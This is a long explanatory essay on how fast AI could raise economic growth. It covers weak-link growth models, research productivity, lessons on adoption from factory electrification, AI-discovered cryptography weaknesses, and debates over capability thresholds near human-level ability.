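Long-run growth in the model depends on whether machines can do the last few tasks. If people must always do 3 per cent of tasks, growth eventually falls to about 0.5 per cent a year, the rate of human improvement assumed in the model, but if machines can do every task, growth explodes. In the first scenario the two paths look the same for about 75 years, so we cannot tell from a few years of growth statistics which one the economy is on.

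Even the slow scenario would be unusual. American income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years, and neither electricity nor the internet changed that trend. Those inventions may only have kept growth from slowing, and Jones thinks AI may do no more. But he also thinks growth could pass 5 per cent if AI eventually automates nearly all the weak links, according to *AI与我们的经济未来* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese translation of his journal article. According to a note in the translation, Jones became a paid employee of Anthropic on 30 June 2026, and the company first approached him after he had finished the article.

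The economists Moll and Imas reach a similar conclusion, though they accept that AI's abilities are growing very rapidly. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), they consider economic growth above 10 per cent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4 to 5 per cent as a more reasonable baseline. Amodei has suggested 10 to 15 per cent, but Moll and Imas point out that his company's economic model reaches double digits only in its "extreme" scenario.

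### When extra intelligence stops helping

The neuroscientist Konrad Kording and the economist Ioana Marinescu apply the same reasoning to intelligence in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (2025). They divide the economy into an intelligence sector, whose work people could do remotely, and a physical sector, whose work needs a body or a place. Surgery and classroom teaching belong to the physical sector, however much thought they require. Their baseline elasticity between the two sectors is below 1, based on studies of labour and capital in manufacturing.

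Adding intelligence then raises output by less and less, up to a limit. Suppose the intelligence sector accounts for 60 per cent of spending, the elasticity of substitution between intelligence and physical production (σ) is 1/2, and physical production stays fixed. Doubling the amount of intelligence raises output by 43 per cent. Ten times as much intelligence multiplies output by 2.17, a hundred times as much multiplies it by 2.46, and no amount can multiply it by more than 2.5. Going from ten to a hundred times as much adds only 13 per cent.

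In the simulations, wages first rise as AI takes over intelligence tasks and then fall as displaced workers crowd into physical jobs. If the stock of AI doubles every six months, wages keep rising during automation but level off after AI has replaced everyone in the intelligence sector. If physical and intelligence products are substitutes instead, output and wages can grow without limit.

Cooking is one of their examples. A meal needs a cook and a recipe, and they know of no recipe that dramatically increases how much people enjoy food. But some recipes outside cooking have changed physical production enormously. In 1909 Fritz Haber demonstrated how to make ammonia from nitrogen in the air, and the fertiliser that followed let farmers grow far more on the same land. Building the fertiliser plants took decades and a great deal of steel, so intelligence made physical inputs much more valuable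 rather than replacing them. The benefits of intelligence do level off when it only helps people run existing processes better, but the case for this is weaker when it provides a new process.

### Research that keeps getting harder

New processes come from research, and research has been yielding less per researcher. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. For the American economy as a whole, they estimated that research effort must double every 13 years to keep income per person growing at a constant rate.

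Jones and Tonetti build this into their model. With the values they take from Bloom's study,

growth rate of ideas = constant × R / Q^3,

where R is research effort and Q is the stock of ideas. When the stock of ideas doubles, researchers need eight times as much effort to keep it growing at the same rate.

Genewein and colleagues reply that if progress in chips needs 18 times as many researchers, operators can run 18 times as many AI instances. Enough hardware to do this may well exist. According to estimates in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the memory that manufacturers ship through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million agents at once on leading models, while the world has roughly nine million full-time human researchers. The cost of a given level of AI performance has also fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, a fixed budget would buy 18 times as much AI work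 at the same level after about 14 months.

A single increase of that size would speed up the growth of ideas a lot, but only temporarily. Suppose ideas are growing by 1 per cent a year when research effort rises 18-fold and stays there. By the equation above, the next ten years would produce about 62 years' worth of ideas at the old rate, but growth would fall back to 1 per cent after about 31 years. To sustain faster growth, operators would have to keep adding instances, and the growth rate of ideas would settle at a third of the growth rate of research effort.

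The reply also assumes that an instance supplies everything a researcher does. If thinking accounts for half the cost of research, with equipment, materials and patients accounting for the rest, then 18 times as much thinking yields only about 1.9 times as much research when σ is 1/2. The gain would be smaller in drug development, where thinking is a smaller part of the cost.

### Research or ordinary work

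Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett dispute the fourth premise in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They expect AI to create most of its value by doing ordinary jobs throughout the economy. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D?* summarises their historical evidence that research and development has accounted for only about 20 per cent of growth in labour productivity.

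Erdil and Barnett also argue that there would never be a period in which AI transformed research while leaving the rest of the economy to people. Most of a researcher's work, they say, takes initiative, the ability to work with images and other media, and coherence over long tasks, as well as reasoning. An AI with all those abilities could also do most other jobs, which far outnumber research jobs.

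The 20 per cent figure probably understates what research contributes. Growth accounting of this kind usually counts only what research earns for the firms that pay for it, so it misses much of what others gain by copying them. It also counts new machines as investment, even though someone had to invent them. Jones and Tonetti attribute most past growth to machines getting better and doing more tasks, both of which depend on earlier ideas.

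The events of 2026 partly fit the argument about timing. AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis well before it could do most office jobs unaided, so it can transform part of a research field without first automating the economy. But a person still chose the direction of that proof, and Erdil and Barnett were writing about replacing researchers completely. The record so far supports their argument about value, because the famous solutions have had hardly any economic effect.

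Broad automation has not had much effect yet either. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), finds that AI's effect on aggregate productivity still appears small and that the recent pickup in productivity probably has older causes. They finished most of the analysis in June, before the autumn's results, and most firms were not yet using AI intensively or at all.

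### What the critics dispute

People who expect much faster growth mostly disagree with these models about a few numbers.

| Question | Parameter | Value that implies slow growth | Value that implies fast growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can plenty of one task make up for too little of another? | Elasticity σ | 0.2 to 0.5 | Close to 1 or above |
| How fast do machines take over the tasks that people still do? | Automation rate | About 2% of them a year | Nearly all of them by about 2030 |
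| Will some essential tasks always need people? | Share never automated | A few per cent | Zero |
| How quickly does research get harder? | Power of Q in the equation for ideas | 3 | Closer to 0 |
| How much of the economy does a solution affect? | Share s | A few per cent | More than half, if the solution removes a severe weak link |

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) raises several of these points against Jones and Tonetti. In their model, one common stock of ideas improves all tasks, whereas real firms would aim their research at the tasks holding them back. The model also omits digital workers, who could do the tasks that now depend on slowly improving people. Its parameters come from decades when no machine could read scientific literature, so AI might change how quickly research gets harder. The essay acknowledges that suggesting such changes is far easier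 than building a model that includes them, and it does not estimate how much they would matter.

The elasticity between labour and AI may also change as automation spreads. *AI and Scale* (2026), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, models computer vision and finds that this elasticity falls from above 1 to below 1. AI would then replace workers easily at first and run into weak links later, so a fast start would not be a reliable guide to later effects.

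The blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) focuses on the automation rate. It predicts that general-purpose robots will match a typical worker by around 2030 and that growth will reach at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, compared with 13 per cent in Jones's fastest scenario. It also argues that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. That goes too far, because the post also expects energy to limit growth after 2030, and the elasticity would still determine how much an energy shortage held back everything else. But machines can build power stations much faster than a country can raise and train more workers, so growth could indeed be far higher than in Jones's scenarios.

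Small differences in these parameters have large consequences. Jones and Tonetti give an approximate measure of how strongly growth feeds on itself:

Φ = (0.5% + x/(1 − σ)) / 3%

Here x is the automation rate, 0.5 per cent is how fast people improve at their tasks, and 3 per cent is the initial growth rate of output. If Φ is above 1, growth eventually explodes even with a constant population. With σ at 0.3, Φ is almost exactly 1 at the historical automation rate of 1.7 per cent and about 2 at the computer industry's rate of 4 per cent. With σ at 0.5, Φ is 1.3 at the historical rate. The economy may therefore already be close to the threshold, but in the March version of the model, growth takes about 40 years to explode even when Φ is 2.

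A different objection is that a solution may remove a weak link instead of improving a strong one. Suppose there are ten equally important tasks, with σ at 1/2, and the economy can do ten units of nine of them but only one unit of the tenth. The tenth then takes 53 per cent of spending. Making one of the nine strong tasks unlimited raises output by 6 per cent, and making all nine unlimited raises it by 90 per cent. Raising the weak task to ten units also increases output by 90 per cent. A single solution can therefore be worth as much as unlimited progress on every other task, if it fixes the weak one. Weak links tend to be expensive, so people have usually spent a lot of effort on them already. Those that remain may therefore be good candidates for intractable problems, but a proof or a formula would not solve many of them, such as caring for a confused patient through the night.

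The share s is also misleading for goods that do not exist yet. Nathan Rothschild, one of the richest men in the world, died in 1836 of an infected abscess that a cheap antibiotic would probably cure today. Nobody spent anything on antibiotics then, so a formula based on spending shares would have valued them at zero. Jones and Tonetti's model has the same gap, because it contains only tasks that people have always done and treats inventions as better ways of doing them. They tried a version with new kinds of goods and report that it gave many of the same predictions. Brynjolfsson's history of new goods suggests the omission could still matter.

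GDP also misses much of the value of such discoveries. Jones values preventing one death at $10 million, a standard figure. Cancer kills about 600,000 Americans a year, so preventing all those deaths would be worth about $6 trillion a year, roughly a fifth of US GDP. Many economists would use a lower figure for older patients, and no single discovery is likely to cure every cancer. But even a tenth of that sum is about as much as the country spends on software, and little of it would appear in the growth statistics.

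## How fast solutions are adopted

In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind gave oranges and lemons to two sailors with scurvy, and both improved within a week. The Royal Navy did not issue lemon juice across its fleet until 1795. Part of the difficulty was preserving the juice on long voyages. Lind recommended boiling it down to a syrup, but heat destroys vitamin C, so the syrup hardly worked.

Dexamethasone spread much faster. Britain's National Health Service made it a standard treatment for severe Covid-19 in June 2020, on the day the RECOVERY trial announced its result. Hospitals already stocked the drug, doctors knew how to use it, and nothing else on the ward had to change.

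### Four stages from discovery to effect

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, divide the path from a new AI ability to its effects into four stages. People invent a method, turn it into a product, start using the product, and then reorganise their work around it. *Lab vs. Life* describes the last stage as changes to processes, organisational structures, laws and norms. The AI examples below come from Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*.

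| Stage | Factory electricity | AI | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Reliable motors of more than one horsepower | Large language models | Research and experiments |
| Product | Motors suited to particular machines | A code editor with AI | Making it reliable and cheap enough for a particular job |
| Adoption | Owners replace the steam engine with a motor | People with no training build simple apps | Price, existing equipment and the time it takes to learn |
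| Reorganisation | Owners rebuild the factory around small motors | Software tailored to each user | Old buildings, contracts and laws, and the need for many people to agree |

A small change to a product can sometimes remove a delay in adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) report in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT users were using them on any given day. Use rose sharply after GPT-5 began choosing automatically when to think.

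Reorganisation is harder to speed up because one person usually can't do it alone. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the cost of keeping it is enormous.

### How factories switched to electricity

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long metal shafts that ran beneath the ceiling of every floor, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, describes the drawbacks. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order of the work. The shafts turned all day even when only a few machines were running, and one breakdown could stop the whole factory.

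American manufacturers probably began using electric motors in 1883. At first they replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts. In the 1890s some installed several motors, each driving a short shaft for a group of machines. The last step was unit drive, in which every machine had its own motor. Owners could then remove the shafts, arrange machines in the order of the work, and use overhead cranes anywhere in the building.

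Saving energy was the smallest part of the benefit. Fuel made up 0.5 to 3 per cent of production costs, and driving machines in groups typically saved 20 to 25 per cent of the coal, so the saving was at most about 0.75 per cent of total costs. Manufacturers told engineers in 1901 that electric driving often raised output by 20 to 30 per cent with the same floor space, machinery and workers. Those reports probably came from the more successful factories, but even a quarter of that gain would have been worth far more than the coal saved.

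Electric motors made up less than 5 per cent of the capacity for driving machinery in 1899, 25 per cent in 1909 and about 78 per cent in 1929. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, give two main reasons for the slow start. Electricity from power companies did not become much cheaper until 1914–1917, partly because the companies had to escape regulation by individual towns before they could build regional networks. Most owners also already had working factories.

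A working factory can delay the adoption of a better one. Suppose an old factory costs $90 per unit to run, while a new electric factory would cost $70 per unit to run, plus $30 per unit for the building and machines. An owner who has already paid for the old factory will keep it, because $90 is less than $100. If factories last 40 years and owners switch only when theirs wear out, it takes 20 years for half of them to switch. But if the electric factory cost only $50 per unit to run, its total cost would be $80, and owners would have a reason to abandon buildings that still worked. A valuable enough solution can therefore spread much faster than old equipment wears out.

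Many owners rebuilt in the 1920s, when investment was booming. Total factor productivity in American manufacturing had grown by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades, but it grew by more than 5 per cent a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 groups of industries.

Electricity was only one cause. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and David and Wright report that the hourly wages of industrial workers rose 50 to 70 per cent relative to other prices within a decade. Employers hired more carefully and kept workers longer. The old methods also survived in places. One shoe factory in Maine used an electric motor to turn overhead shafts until 1962.

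*The dynamo, the computer and ChatGPT* recounts how Paul David used the same history in 1990 to explain why computers had not yet done much for productivity. Steam took even longer. The IMF (2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that steam's gains came only after 1830, about 60 years after James Watt patented his improved engine.

### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will take decades to transform the economy and society. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't imply small effects.

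Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's benefits and harms arise when people use it, not when a laboratory develops it. Many of the obstacles to its use are outside the AI system, so the system cannot remove them by improving its own design. They therefore think that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change how confident anyone is in their view.

They also argue that AI often speeds up steps that earlier technology had already made fast, while regulation or competition causes the remaining delays. In legal services, for example, both sides may use AI to produce more work without settling disputes any better.

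Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not establish that the effects will take *decades*. They describe the core of their thesis as a very weak claim that many readers find almost tautological. Someone could accept all four stages and still expect AI to get through them in five years. Earlier technologies are evidence that changes requiring new buildings or institutions happen slowly, but adopting dexamethasone required neither.

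Another of their claims is relevant to the first premise of the case for near-human AI, that human limits leave valuable problems unsolved. In 2025 they expected few real-world tasks in which human limits matter enough for AI to far surpass people, as it has in chess. Mathematics now looks like an important exception. They also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained teams at forecasting events such as elections, and the recent proofs do not test that prediction.

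Kapoor and Narayanan developed the position with Rishi Bommasani in November 2026, when the three announced a research organisation named STABL. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but people and organisations to set the pace of change. They reject the view that superintelligence will remove every obstacle, and also the view that institutions should stay as they are and technology should be made to fit them.

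Kapoor and colleagues use drug trials as an example. They want to ask whether simulations could replace some tests and whether regulators could work differently, whereas many people end the discussion by noting that trials take years. If such changes are possible, the pace of adoption is partly a choice, and the slow spread of electricity is a less reliable guide to how long AI will take.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged in 2025 that their thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI automated AI research. Kapoor and colleagues report that in a first test of this, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the research papers written by leading agents. This is evidence about how fast people and machines can invent new methods, but not about how fast anyone will adopt them.

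### Why AI could spread faster than electricity

Critics doubt that earlier technologies are the right comparison. *AI is not normal technology* grants that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but argues that this would not show that AI is like earlier technologies.

Most users of AI need little new equipment. A manufacturer switching to electricity in 1900 had to buy motors and wire a building, but an office worker can use AI on a computer that the firm already owns. Firms therefore have much less reason to wait for old equipment to wear out, as steam-powered factories did. AI companies do have to build data centres, but each one can serve customers all over the world.

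ChatGPT reached about 100 million users in two months. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that "deployment is not diffusion", meaning that giving people a tool is different from changing how they work. After the first rush of curious users, ChatGPT took about another year to reach 200 million. They also cite surveys by the American Medical Association in which the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11 per cent in 2023 to 12 per cent in 2024. Models have improved enormously since then, so those figures are weak evidence of how many doctors would use the models of 2026.

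AI can also help people adopt AI. An AI agent can connect a firm's old databases, rewrite its software and train its staff, whereas an electric motor could not redesign a factory. In 2025 OpenAI was still sending engineers to help customers such as the tractor maker John Deere. Agents might do much of that work, which would remove a shortage of skilled people. But agents could not change the law on who is liable when a doctor follows bad advice from AI, or make a hospital's departments agree on a new way of working.

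Some users can reorganise themselves around AI without waiting for anyone else to change. An army or a trading firm can do this, and a new company can compete with old ones instead of waiting for them to adapt. If such a company starts with 1 per cent of a market of constant size and increases its sales by 50 per cent a year, it will have half the market in just under ten years. If its sales double every year, it will take less than six. This is much faster than factory electrification, though not sudden. In medicine and other regulated fields, the company would also need permission to operate.

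### What the adoption figures measure

About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60 per cent. Electric motors took about 26 years from their first use in a factory to reach a quarter of capacity, whereas ChatGPT was four years old in November 2026.

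However, the motors were powering a quarter of the machinery, while a business counts as using AI even if it uses it for very little. If all firms were the same size and a quarter of them used AI for a tenth of their work, AI would be involved in only 2.5 per cent of all work. A study by Alexander Bick and colleagues found that about 40 per cent of American adults under 65 used generative AI in 2024, but that it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

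Gallup, which surveys employees instead of firms, reports in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) that 53 per cent used AI at work at least a few times a year and 16 per cent used it daily. The 53 per cent can be higher than the Census figure because large firms employ many people and some employees use AI without their employer's involvement. Daily use is a better sign that someone has changed how they work, but it does not show whether the work has improved.

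McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) comes closer to measuring results. The share of companies reporting *any* effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37 per cent. This fits the idea that reorganisation lags behind use, but the figure could miss real gains. A company counts the same whether AI raised its profit by 0.1 per cent or 20 per cent, so the total effect could have grown while the share stayed flat. The figure can also miss gains that go to customers, because profits may not change if every firm in an industry uses AI to cut costs and competition then forces them all to cut prices.

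None of these surveys measures the value of solved problems, because people can benefit from something AI helped to find without using AI themselves. If rentosertib works, a doctor could prescribe it without using AI, and prescribing or taking it would not add to the Census or Gallup figures. Tens of thousands of people might live longer because one company used AI. The surveys are therefore much better evidence about AI as cheap labour, which depends on many employers adopting it. To measure the value of a solution, researchers would have to count the people who benefit and estimate how much the benefit is worth to them.

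### When institutions hold a solution back

Institutions can also deliberately keep people from using a solution. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and posed no immediate threat to the public. They had told the US government, had restricted access to the findings, and would not publish their methods. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

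Attackers could use such a discovery much faster than defenders could respond, because an attacker needs only one working method, while defenders have to replace the vulnerable cryptography in browsers, banks, phones and government offices. Replacements already exist in the post-quantum cryptography standards that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2024. These are designed to resist quantum computers, and the newly found weaknesses do not affect them.

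But adoption has been slow. In 2022 the US government set 2035 as the target for moving its own systems. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move theirs in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. Without a deadline, such changes can take more than a decade. Researchers found a serious weakness in SHA-1, a method for verifying data, in 2005, but the main web browsers kept trusting website certificates that relied on it until 2017.

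Secrecy gives defenders time, but it protects some information better than the rest. The mathematician Michele Mosca has a simple rule for this. Suppose a message must stay secret for x years, the move to safe cryptography takes y years, and attackers will be able to break the old cryptography in z years. Messages are at risk if

x + y > z.

An attacker can record encrypted messages now and read them later. If medical records must stay private for ten years and a hospital takes one year to switch to new encryption, then keeping an attack on the old encryption secret for three years would protect the hospital's live systems but not all of the messages that attackers had recorded.

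The government may have wanted to restrict the research as well as the results. The National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign codes and protects American government communications. According to a New York Times report summarised by Faisal (2026) in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the agency had asked both companies weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research and to limit any further work to a small team that coordinated with it. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) likens the arrangement to a secret system of regulation. In *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, Barrett (2026) reports that the agency disputes accounts that it requested a pause. The companies' joint statement did not announce a pause.

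Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argues that people can trust a cryptographic system only after experts have tried hard to break it. She adds that such discoveries may not stay within one country or a few laboratories, so a pause would not stop adversaries from making them. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the subject.

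The companies' account supports her second point. If two laboratories found weaknesses separately within months, a third could probably do the same. A pause at those two would then leave defenders knowing less about which systems to replace and would not slow the other laboratories. A pause could still help if the two were well ahead of everyone else and defenders used the time to replace vulnerable systems.

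How much secrecy makes sense also depends on how soon anyone could use the discovery. On 30 November Anthropic published a different set of AI-assisted results, on the lattice problems behind some post-quantum cryptography. Goldwasser explains that the new attack would need astronomically large quantum resources to threaten systems now in use, so publishing it let cryptographers study it while giving attackers almost nothing they could use.

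## Whether the large effects begin at near-human ability

A boat that gets slightly better every year may one day reach an island that no earlier boat could. AI Impacts uses this example to explain payoff thresholds, points where a small gain in ability brings a large gain in value. If the large effects of AI are to begin when machines become about as capable as a typical person, there should be a threshold somewhere near that level. Otherwise they could begin earlier, while machines surpass people at only a few tasks, or much later. (AI that improves AI is a separate route to large effects, and it could also start before or after that point.)

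### Why a valuable threshold is expensive to reach

AI Impacts doubts that thresholds often produce sudden gains in value. Suppose guns became a hundred times as useful once their bullets travelled at 500 metres per second, and today's guns fire them at only 100. Manufacturers who knew this would spend heavily to reach 500 ahead of ordinary progress, even if a fast gun cost almost a hundred times as much to make as a slow one. Bullet speed would then jump, but buyers would gain little at first because the better gun would be so expensive.

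The first near-human AI might be expensive in the same way. If it cost a hundred times a person's wage to run, and that cost fell fourfold each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, its cost would match the wage after about 3.3 years. Even a sudden gain in ability would then affect the economy gradually.

This reply works only if people know about the threshold in advance and can reach it sooner by spending more. With nuclear weapons, they did not know early enough. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) suggests that governments realized the bomb was possible only after it was already well worth a huge effort. AI also differs from guns because much of its cost is in training, which a developer pays for once, so copies could be cheap for buyers from the start.

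Another argument, specific to AI, is that where people do nearly all the mental work, a machine slightly worse than they are might earn almost nothing, while one slightly better might replace them everywhere. AI Impacts replies that people differ widely in skill and that machines will overtake them at different times on different tasks. For example, software may take work from bookkeepers years before it takes work from negotiators.

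### How often technologies have jumped

In its original assessment, AI Impacts had confirmed only about five advances that each equaled more than ten years of earlier progress. It judged a large discontinuity in any technology extremely unlikely, and found no convincing reason to expect one near human-level AI.

In the later historical study, Grace and her colleagues examined 38 trends, such as the height of buildings and the speed of crossing the Atlantic. Ten events clearly brought more than a century of progress at once, and about a third of the trends contained at least one such jump. These jumps accounted for 14 per cent of the progress in an average trend. Grace concluded that discontinuities were more common than she had thought.

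Large jumps were still rare in any given year, with an average chance of about 0.1 per cent per trend, or 1 per cent over ten years. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group updated with these results in 2020, treats the figures as a loose upper bound because the researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. But AI could affect many trends. At the same rate, a hundred trends would contain about one large jump per decade, though nobody could predict which trend it would be in.

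Jumps were more common in measures that mattered less. Trends in a single feature of a product, such as the size of ships, averaged 4.6 jumps of at least ten years' progress, compared with 0.3 for trends closer to a product's purpose, such as how much cotton one worker could clean in a day. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it lost money for years. The first telegraph cable across the Atlantic brought more than 2,000 years of progress in the speed of a short message, but it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was still faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words. Nuclear weapons brought about 7,000 years of progress in explosive power per unit of weight, but AI Impacts found no clear improvement in explosive power per dollar.

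A jump can still be a sign that faster progress will follow. The rate of progress changed sharply at least once in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those a sharp change coincided with a jump. For example, after physicists discovered a material in 1987 that superconducts at a much higher temperature, the record temperature rose by 5.7 degrees a year, up from 0.41.

### When one ability makes another count

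Thresholds did cause some of the historical jumps. Aeroplanes became faster for years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic, because none could fly that far without stopping. The first nonstop flight across, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best passenger ships.

Long-range missiles are an even clearer case. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it can go far only if it starts fast. Ignoring air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, a missile with just enough speed to cover a distance R has an average ground speed of

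√(g × R / 2),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For the 2,600 kilometres of a short Atlantic crossing, that is about 7,000 knots. The fastest aircraft in the group's record of Atlantic crossings averaged 288 knots. The first missile with enough range therefore had to beat it more than twentyfold, however gradually rockets had improved. Grace points out that anyone watching both trends could have predicted the jump.

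AI's speed might follow the same pattern as the missile's. An AI that thinks a hundred times as fast as a person gains nothing from its speed on a task it cannot finish, but once it can finish the task, it may be far faster than any person. Drivers can already borrow a computer's skill at navigation, but AI Impacts acknowledges that people cannot borrow some other strengths. For example, a human driver cannot borrow the quick reactions of a computer that drives dangerously.

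Copying can make an existing jump larger but is unlikely to create one. A company that has built one near-human system could soon run millions of instances, but AI Impacts argues that almost all software is easy to copy. A new audio player can spread to millions of computers, though each of them already has a slightly worse one. Similarly, millions of near-human instances would mostly replace millions of slightly less capable ones.

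A new technology may also start high on a measure that did not exist before. For example, the Wright brothers' first aircraft was already 40 feet wide, and nobody had built a series of smaller ones starting at the size of a sparrow. AI Impacts considers such cases unimportant, because a new ability that mattered would also improve some older, broader measure, such as how much profit people can make from their resources.

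People solved one of the seven Millennium problems in the prize's first 26 years, and then AI helped solve two more within three months. At the earlier rate, two solutions would have taken about 52 years, so this is a discontinuity on a measure that predates the AI systems. But the earlier rate is based on a single success, so the estimate is very rough, and economic output has shown no comparable jump.

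### Brains, language and culture

The best-known evidence for a threshold comes from human evolution. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that human and chimpanzee brains have the same main parts. Human brains are three or four times as large and somewhat differently wired, but they have no extra part for engineering. Our ancestors' brains grew gradually, yet of the two species only humans have been to the Moon.

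The supplement compares this to a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron releases k more on average, and k is below 1, a single neutron leads to a total of

1 / (1 − k)

neutrons, counting itself. The total is 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99. At 1 or above, the reaction can grow without limit. A little more uranium can therefore make an enormous difference without any new physics.

AI Impacts replies that evolution selected our ancestors for surviving and reproducing, not for doing science. Chimpanzees therefore don't show how much science a brain of their size could do if evolution had selected for scientific ability, as AI developers do. AI Impacts adds that people may owe their success more to language and sharing discoveries than to individual intelligence.

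Katja Grace develops the second reply in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She imagines Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, and Bob, an average American today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob benefits from what people have worked out since Alice's time and from living among millions of people who trade with each other. Grace adds that geniuses today live much like everyone else. Her argument fits the timing of farming, which began more than 100,000 years after human brains reached about their modern size.

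However, culture could have a threshold too. Suppose each generation passes on a fraction r of what it knows, and the next generation adds one unit of new knowledge. The total levels off at 1/(1 − r) units, the same formula as for the neutrons. Passing on 90 per cent leads to a total of 10 units, and passing on 99 per cent leads to 100. Slightly better language or memory could therefore have made people much more powerful even if individuals became no better at solving problems.

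AI has already received much of this benefit. Models learn from human writing, so they had some knowledge of language, science and industry from the start, as *If Anyone Builds It* acknowledges. They are still bad at remembering and building on what they learn while working. The supplement suggests that fixing this might make something "click". If it did, progress could be sudden, but that need not happen when AI reaches the ability of a typical person.

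Size alone is a poor guide to where a threshold might be. GPT-3 had more than a hundred times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) as GPT-2, a far larger increase than from a chimpanzee's brain to a human's. AI Impacts also argues that if extra hardware brought unusually large gains, developers would already be using a lot of it before AI reached human level.

### Where there is little left to gain

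Surpassing people is worth little if people already do a task almost as well as it can be done. Grace calls the room for improvement above human ability "headroom". No machine can beat a careful person at noughts and crosses. If forks are already 95 per cent as good as they can be, a perfect designer could make them only about 5 per cent better. Weather forecasting may also leave little headroom, because chaos limits how far ahead anyone can predict. Competition can also cancel out the gains, as when prosecutors and defendants both get better AI lawyers.

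Grace guesses that there is a lot of headroom overall. She expects it in tasks that people do by clumsy methods, such as mental arithmetic, and in tasks where speed adds value and only thinking takes time. If there is less headroom, she imagines a brief golden age of science until the easy discoveries run out again. After that, progress would be very fast only in fields where thinking was the main bottleneck, and medicine is not one of them.

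The objection is much stronger for ordinary work than for intractable problems. An unsolved problem must leave room for improvement, although the solution may not be worth much. But that room begins at a different level for each task, which counts against a single threshold at human ability. Machines surpassed people at arithmetic, for example, long before they could hold a conversation.

### Theorems before freelance work

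AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis in the same month that the best available system still failed at most of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, a set of ordinary freelance work. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the index contains 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total. People compare each result with a professional's work, and the score is how often the AI's version is at least as good. The projects include architecture, animation and data analysis, and the median one takes a professional 11.5 hours, according to 新智元 (2026), a Chinese technology publication.

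The best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 per cent by July 2026. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gave 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

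Better models explain only part of the rise. The July tests added a second agent that criticised each result as a demanding client would and sent it back for more work. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models tested.

Gradual progress can still bring AI's cost per success below what a professional charges. The average project paid a professional $600. If Fable 5 spent its full $150 on every project and succeeded on 15.8 per cent of them, each success would cost about $950. With the same spending and a success rate of 41.3 per cent, each would cost about $360. This comparison leaves out the cost of checking which results are acceptable, and AI may succeed mostly on the cheaper projects. Still, AI could go from too expensive to worth buying within a few months, for one kind of work at a time.

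The index also sets a higher standard than near-human ability. A typical person could not match both a professional architect and a professional animator, and would probably score much lower than 41.3 per cent. By that comparison, Fable 5.2 is already well above the typical person. It falls short in other ways, so it may be impossible to say when AI becomes "near-human".

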